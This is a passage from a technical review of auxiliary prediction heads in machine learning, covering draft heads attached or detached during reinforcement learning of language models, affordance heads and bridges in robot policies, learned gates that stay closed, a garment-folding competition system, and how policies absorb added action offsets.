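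Wang and colleagues explain the damage by estimating how one update changes the expected reward. Write *g* for the gradient of the reward objective, *m* for the gradient that the draft head sends into the model, η for the learning rate and *L* for a limit on how sharply the objective curves. The head then changes the guaranteed improvement by

$$\Delta = \eta\lambda(1 - L\eta)\, g^\top m \;-\; \frac{L\eta^2\lambda^2}{2}\,\lVert m \rVert^2$$

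The first term is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term always hurts the policy, because any extra movement disturbs its update.

With cross-entropy, the first term should be close to zero when half of the answers in a batch are right. Cross-entropy makes the tokens of all the answers more likely, while the policy gradient makes those of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. Their agreement on the right answers and conflict on the wrong ones roughly cancel, leaving only the downside.

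In the third row of the table, the draft head therefore trains on the same reward-based objective as the policy. On AIME24, this setup scored slightly higher than the detached head after 30 steps (48.9% against 48.3%) but lower at the end (38.9% against 45.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two gradients losing alignment as training continues, while the downside persists.

To fix this, they recalculate the weight at every step by dividing an estimate of the first term by an estimate of ‖*m*‖². The weight is large early in training and decays to nearly zero, so by the end the head is almost detached. It can also turn negative, in which case the model moves against the head's objective. The adaptive weight beat detaching in all three settings, by 1.7 to 2.8 points on average. This is encouraging, but more than half of the largest gain comes from a ten-point rise on AIME25,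 where scores varied widely between He and colleagues' runs.

### Joint training or its weight

Neither study settles what causes the collapse, because neither varied the weight λ of an attached cross-entropy loss. By the formula, the harm grows with λ² when the gradients are unrelated, so cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 should reduce the harm to a hundredth.

Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the reward-based loss, and their results don't fit the formula well. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 should have made the penalty a hundred times as large, but average accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.6%. The scores for weights of 0.1 and 0.5 are identical on all six tests, which may be a copying error. If they used an adaptive optimiser, as is usual, it would have limited the size of the steps however large the gradient was. The formula also gives only a lower bound on the improvement, so a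 smaller value doesn't prove that the model improves less.

At a weight of 0.1, replacing cross-entropy with the reward-based loss recovered 9.7 of the 11.2 points that MiMo had lost with DAPO. The head's training objective therefore matters at least as much as the weight, within the range tested. Joint training works well in pretraining, so it is not a problem in itself. verl reports a similar contrast for MiMo, where an attached draft loss of weight 0.1 noticeably affected reinforcement learning, but the draft layer had only a limited effect on the main loss in supervised training.

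The best-supported explanation is that the damage comes from training the model to imitate its own answers, both good and bad, with a weight large enough to compete with the reward. The weight probably affects how severe the damage is, and a higher one might explain why the GrowMTP models fell to zero while those of Wang and colleagues lost 11 to 17 points. But the studies also used different models, and He and colleagues drafted three tokens per cycle from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Separating these causes would require training the same model at several values of this weight, starting well below 0.1.

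All the GrowMTP runs, including the two that collapsed, used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model. Its weight was only 0.01, compared with 1 in Phasic Policy Gradient. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a KL penalty does not prevent collapse if it is too weak.

### What developers do

Developers of large models mostly avoid the question by preventing the draft loss from updating the policy. He and colleagues cite GLM-4.5, whose head was trained with a detached cross-entropy loss, and Nemotron 3 Super, whose head stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA trained the Nemotron head again afterward with the main model frozen. They also list GLM-5 and Cursor's Composer 2 as models with detached heads. For several others, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next, they found no published account of what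 happened to the head during reinforcement learning. The verl library also recommends detaching the head.

These heads work well enough to be worth keeping. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports an average of 3.45 tokens per cycle, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports 2.76, though on different prompts. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), five drafts per cycle made rollouts 1.46 times as fast during reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit came from the longest answers, which delay the rest of the batch.

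### Forecasts of tokens

A detached draft head reads the policy's hidden state throughout training and predicts what the policy will do next, without changing the policy. Its predictions are of limited use for inspection because they cover only tokens, and at most the next seven in these experiments. The model checks those tokens within the same cycle, so an observer can soon read the actual ones. OpenAI Five's tower forecasts were informative because they came before anyone could see the tower fall.

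The forecasts also don't show what the model is trying to do. A draft head may correctly predict the words "so the answer is", but the model can write them after a sound argument or after a guess. A probe trained to predict a decision, such as whether a model will speak or stay silent, predicts something closer to an intention.

A good forecast is also not strong evidence about the hidden state. The GrowMTP head receives each token it has just drafted as well as the hidden state, and it can draw on its own record of the preceding text. It is in effect a small language model and could predict many common phrases from the text alone. To find out how much the hidden state contributes, researchers would need to train a head of the same size on the text without the hidden state.

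An acceptance rate that climbs towards its maximum may be a sign that the policy is collapsing, so researchers should test the model on held-out problems before they attribute the rise to a better draft head.

A second detached head could learn a more informative target from GrowMTP's records by predicting, partway through an answer, whether the model will get the problem right. The records contain hidden states from throughout each answer, and training also establishes which answers are correct.

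## Robot policies that take a detached head's output as input

Some robot policies take a prediction head's output as an input, so even a detached head can change the robot's actions. This effect is more direct than that of OpenAI Five's net worth head, which changed the agent's actions through the item-buying script. These policies also have no correction like the acceptance rule, which keeps a draft head from changing a language model's token probabilities.

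### Affordance maps

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a head to a vision-language-action policy, a robot policy built on a pretrained model that processes images and text. The pretrained model, called the trunk, is Qwen3-VL-2B, which receives two camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". A second network, the action expert, takes the trunk's hidden states and outputs a short sequence of movements. The researchers trained the policy only to imitate recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They used no reward, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

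An affordance is an action that a scene makes possible, such as grasping a mug by its handle. The head predicts something narrower, the place where the gripper will next make contact as part of the task. To make the labels, the researchers replayed each demonstration in the simulator, which keeps track of every contact. For each frame, they looked ahead to the first object that the gripper touched and found the pixel *u*\* where that contact appears in each camera image. The label is a bright spot around this pixel:

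$$A(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - u^* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

While the robot reaches for a mug, the spot stays on the mug. Once the robot has grasped it, the spot moves to the plate where the mug should go. The head forecasts the next stage of the task, much as OpenAI Five's heads forecast the next tower. If there are two bowls on the table, the head has to use the instruction to find the right one.

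### The stop-gradient and the bridge

In preliminary experiments, An and colleagues let the affordance loss train the trunk. Success on the tasks that depend most on the instruction fell from 94% to below 32%. In their main table, they report 62% for an attached head, also from a preliminary configuration, and do not explain the difference. The policy without a head reached 90.6%, far above both figures. The attached-head policy in the table still solved every trial in the suite that tests different objects, so it had kept its general ability to move and grasp. The researchers conclude that the affordance gradient damaged the link between language and objects that the trunk had learned in pretraining.

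They then detached the head, which reads several of the trunk's layers and also receives the instruction directly. The trunk processes its input in order, and the images come before the instruction, so its hidden states for the images contain nothing about the instruction.

A learned matrix *W*, which An and colleagues call the bridge, carries the head's output back to the policy. It takes a feature vector *r* from the middle of the head, because the finished map shows only where the contact will be. In the simplest version, the bridge adds this feature to the visual features *v* that the action expert receives:

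$$v' = v + W r$$

In the other version, a linear layer combines *v* and *r* into a new vector, which can distort the original visual features.

The stop-gradient blocks the affordance loss's gradient from reaching the trunk, but the policy is no longer unchanged in any of the three senses. The head's layers now help compute the action, and the affordance loss trains those layers. The affordance loss also affects the trunk indirectly, because the action loss still trains the trunk and that loss's gradient depends on *v*′, which includes the head's feature.

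### Why a bridge that starts at zero can stay near zero

Engineers who add a new pathway to a pretrained network often start its weights at zero, as Berner and colleagues did when they enlarged OpenAI Five's network. The weights then grow only if that reduces the loss. An and colleagues compared a bridge whose weights start at zero with one whose weights start at ordinary random values. The table gives success rates in percent. The Goal suite depends most on the instruction, and the Long suite contains tasks with several stages.

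| Head and bridge | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Attached head (preliminary configuration) | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Detached, combined by a layer, zero start | 99.4 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| Detached, added, zero start | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Detached, combined by a layer, random start | 98.0 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 95.8 |
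| Detached, added, random start | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

The bridges that started at zero grew to only a few percent of the size of the ordinary visual pathway. The gradient for the added version shows why this can happen:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v'}\, r^\top$$

This need not be zero when *W* is zero, so training can still move the bridge away from zero. But the bridge grows only if the action expert's remaining errors are consistently related to *r*. The head computes *r* from the trunk's hidden states and the instruction, which the action expert can also use, so *r* contains the same information in a more convenient form. Early in training, *r* doesn't help because the head has learned little. By the time the head is accurate, the action expert may have learned to do without *r*.

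With random initialization, the action expert has to handle *r* from the first step. The action loss started about ten times higher but recovered within a few hundred steps, and by then the expert had formed its own features around the head's.

Each average in the table comes from 2,000 trials, so the difference between two policies has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points from chance in the trials alone. The gains from a random start, 2.0 and 2.7 points, are well above that, but the half-point advantage of adding over combining is smaller. An and colleagues trained each version only once, however, so the variation in these averages between training runs is unknown. The random start did help in both versions of the bridge, which is some reassurance.

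### Does the policy use the affordance prediction?

To find out whether the policy depended on the bridge, An and colleagues replaced the bridge's output with zeros during test runs. With a bridge initialized at zero, success barely changed, from 94.8% to 95.6% on Goal and from 82.6% to 83.2% on Long. In a preliminary experiment with a randomly initialized bridge, success on Goal dropped by 28 points.

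The first result is puzzling because the policy with the nearly inert bridge still beat the policy without a head by 4.2 points on Goal. An and colleagues suggest that the head acted as a regularizer, changing how the action expert trained but not how it worked afterward. But a detached head with a tiny bridge has few ways to affect that training, such as through the bridge's small early output or through shared gradient clipping, if the trainer used it. The policy also did 2.6 points worse than the headless one on Long, so ordinary variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

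The 28-point drop shows that the policy relied on the bridge, but not that the added input made training more successful. SkyNet's losses without ego conditioning have the same limitation. The missing control is a policy with the same head and random bridge but no affordance loss. An and colleagues do not specify whether the action loss also trains the head through the bridge. If it does, the head could help simply by adding layers. They report that changing the weight of the affordance loss had little effect on performance, which makes this control more important.

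An and colleagues also gave the true affordance map to a policy as a third input image. That policy averaged 88.3% success, compared with 94.0% for a matching policy without the map, and scored 19 points lower on Long. Mirowski and colleagues similarly found that predicting depth helped a maze agent more than receiving it as input. An and colleagues conclude that the policy has to learn the signal by predicting it. But the true map entered through the trunk, whereas the predicted feature entered through the bridge, so the experiment changed both the signal's source and its route into the policy.

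The head works well as an inspection tool. On new frames, its predicted contact point lands within a few pixels of the true one, even when the scene contains two identical objects. In the remaining failures on Long, the policy usually chose the right target but placed the object badly, for example on an occupied burner. An observer can therefore tell a wrong target from a poorly executed movement, although the policy receives the intermediate feature, not the map the observer sees.

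### Gates that close in other models

Pathways that start at zero can also stay closed outside robotics. In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) fed information about the relations between image regions into vision-language models. They multiplied this signal by a learned gate, which supervised training could open if the signal helped. The gate ended within 0.02 of zero in all 15 runs on one model and all three on another.

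A random start might not have helped there. When Farazi and colleagues forced closed gates open on the first of these models, its accuracy on questions about relations changed by less than 0.2 points. They did this after training, so the model had no chance to adapt, but other versions with an open pathway had learned to use it and performed worse as a result. On a third model, removing the trained pathway raised accuracy on these questions by up to 15 points. A pathway can stay closed because training failed to find a good use for it, as An and colleagues believe, or because the pathway isn't useful.

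The size of a gate is also a poor measure of how much its pathway is used. One gate of only 0.005 let through enough of a very large signal to lower performance by 6.7 points. Farazi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a pathway by removing it, as An and colleagues did with their bridge.

### A garment-folding robot with attached heads

The system in *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) has no stop-gradient between its heads and its trunk. It won the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge 2026, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes, with a success rate of 79.63%. The runner-up among the 62 teams reached 73.50%. Larchenko trained the policy by imitation for 20,000 steps, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. For the final on a real robot, where the system came second, Larchenko used only imitation.

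The heads read a learned token that can attend to the camera images but not to the robot's joint positions or the garment-type input. They predict, among other things,

- the probability that the fold will succeed,
- the fraction of the episode already completed,
- the type of garment, and
- the distances between points on the cloth that determine success, both now and 30 frames ahead.

All their gradients flow into the trunk. The action loss has a weight of 1, success has a weight of 0.05, and completion, garment type and present distances have weights of 0.02 each. Most of the future predictions have similar weights, and the largest is 0.1.

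The system won with these weights, but comparing it with An and colleagues' work does not show that small weights make attached heads safe. An and colleagues do not give the weight they used when the affordance loss damaged the trunk. In addition, the damage was to instruction following, an ability Larchenko's policy never had because it receives no text.

The success and completion heads also replaced a separate value network. A successful fold is worth 1 in total and a failed one 0, with part of the reward paid early for progress and withdrawn if the fold fails. The expected remaining reward is therefore the probability of success minus the reward already received. Larchenko didn't trust the predictions enough to subtract this value in full, so the system subtracts a fraction α of it. Ignoring discounting, the credit for one step is

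$$\delta_t = (1-\alpha)\, r_t + \alpha\,(\hat{P}_{t+1} - \hat{P}_t)$$

where *r* is the reward and *P̂* the success head's forecast. Suppose folding a sleeve earns 0.3 and raises the forecast from 40% to 60%. With α at 0.5, the value Larchenko used, the credit is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The system adds up such credits over the following steps, together with a similar term for predicted completion, to estimate each frame's advantage.

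The trainer samples high-advantage frames more often, up to about 55 times as often as those with the lowest advantage. The policy also receives a token that marks frames with a positive advantage, and this token is always on when the robot acts. The trainer reweights the heads' losses to undo the uneven sampling, since a success head trained mainly on high-advantage frames would be too optimistic.

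Two other heads affect the robot's actions directly. One predicts the garment type, which the policy takes as an input but the competition did not supply. The system feeds this prediction back to the policy, and it was over 99% accurate late in training. The other head forecasts how much a proposed movement will change the chance of success. The system generates two or three movements and executes the one with the best forecast. Larchenko reports that these forecasts had practically no correlation with the outcomes, yet choosing among several candidates consistently beat generating just one. Larchenko suggests that the choice matters only at rare critical moments. A comparison with choosing at random would help to test this.

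No ablation isolates the effect of any head, and Larchenko calls the report a case study whose architecture "was not properly ablated". The heads trained the trunk, estimated the advantage and helped select actions, so we can't tell from the competition result how much each role contributed. The real-robot version didn't use the success forecasts or the choice among movements, but it started from a simulation policy that had trained with both.

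The heads helped reveal that the hidden state encoded details of the simulator's rendering that would not transfer to a real robot. When Larchenko shrank the camera images in two stages instead of one, a change people can hardly see, simulated success dropped significantly. The heads' predictions also differed clearly between the two kinds of image.

### An offset that the policy absorbs

A stop-gradient offers even less protection when a head's output is added to the action itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, studied this case in simulated control tasks, using reinforcement learning throughout. Their head predicts nothing. It reads the hidden state *z* and adds an offset to the policy's output, and it trains on the policy's own loss:

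$$a = f\big(W_\mu z + \alpha\, W_h z\big)$$

Here *W*_μ is the policy head, *W*_h the added head, α a learned gate, and *f* a function that keeps the action within bounds. The formula leaves out constant terms. The main experiments use TD3 and SAC, which train a policy by following the gradient of a learned estimate of each action's value.

The gate rose early in training and then usually fell back towards zero without any penalty or schedule. By the end, removing the added head made almost no difference, because the policy head's weights had come to include its contribution. Chen and colleagues call this absorption. It is possible because the two linear heads add up to a single linear head with weights *W*_μ + α*W*_h. If the hidden value is 2, the policy weight 1, the added head's weight 0.5 and the gate 0.4, the output before *f* is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. A policy weight of 1.2 gives the same output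 without the added head.

The loss is the same for these two solutions, so its gradient favors neither. Chen and colleagues show in a simplified setting that random noise in the gradients moves the weights towards the solution in which the gate is zero. In a small model without noise, the gate did not fall.

They compared several arrangements on six tasks. The table shows the offset's size at the end of training as a fraction of its peak, and the drop in score when the head was removed. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best average result of any method tested. For the frozen policy, the drop in score covers 20 tasks.

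| Arrangement | Offset kept | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: the head's gradient also trains the trunk | 10% | 0.003 |
| Detached: a stop-gradient blocks it | 6% | 0.0004 |
| Independent: the head has its own trunk | 55% (TD3), 68% (SAC) | 0.22, 0.55 |
| Frozen: only the head and gate train | 68%, 77% | 0.20, 0.25 |
| Shared, with a nonlinear head | 58–68%, 74–83% | 0.44 to 0.78 |

The policy absorbs an offset if its output layer is trainable and can reproduce the offset exactly. A policy head that reads *z* can't reproduce an offset that is computed from another trunk or is a nonlinear function of *z*. In a further test, Chen and colleagues found that a nonlinear policy head did not absorb a linear offset until they gave the head an extra linear path.

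The stop-gradient made almost no difference to absorption, because the policy trains on the combined action. In the example above, suppose the best output is 3. The policy is 1 short without the offset and only 0.6 short with it, so the offset reduces the correction to the policy head and the trunk. Detaching the head doesn't prevent this, because the stop-gradient blocks only the head's own gradient into the trunk, and the head's output still changes the policy's gradient into it.

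A small drop in score when a head is removed therefore doesn't show that the head had no effect on the policy, because the head may have changed the policy so thoroughly that it is no longer needed. TD3 scored 0.077 higher over 20 tasks with the shared head than without one, though Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison for the detached head. On Atari games, the policy also scored higher after training with a head that was then removed, but the head had almost no effect on the actions in 19 of the 26 games, so the gain is hard to attribute to the head.

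These results may not extend to the policy-gradient agents discussed earlier. Under PPO, the gate stayed close to its starting value in 90 of 100 runs, and the head had almost no effect. The results also don't apply directly to the affordance bridge, which adds a feature inside a policy trained by imitation. But they suggest that if the zeroing test shows no effect at the end of training, the bridge may never have contributed, or it may have contributed early and then become redundant. Recording the bridge's output throughout training would help distinguish these cases, and comparing several runs with and without the head would show whether it changed the final policy.
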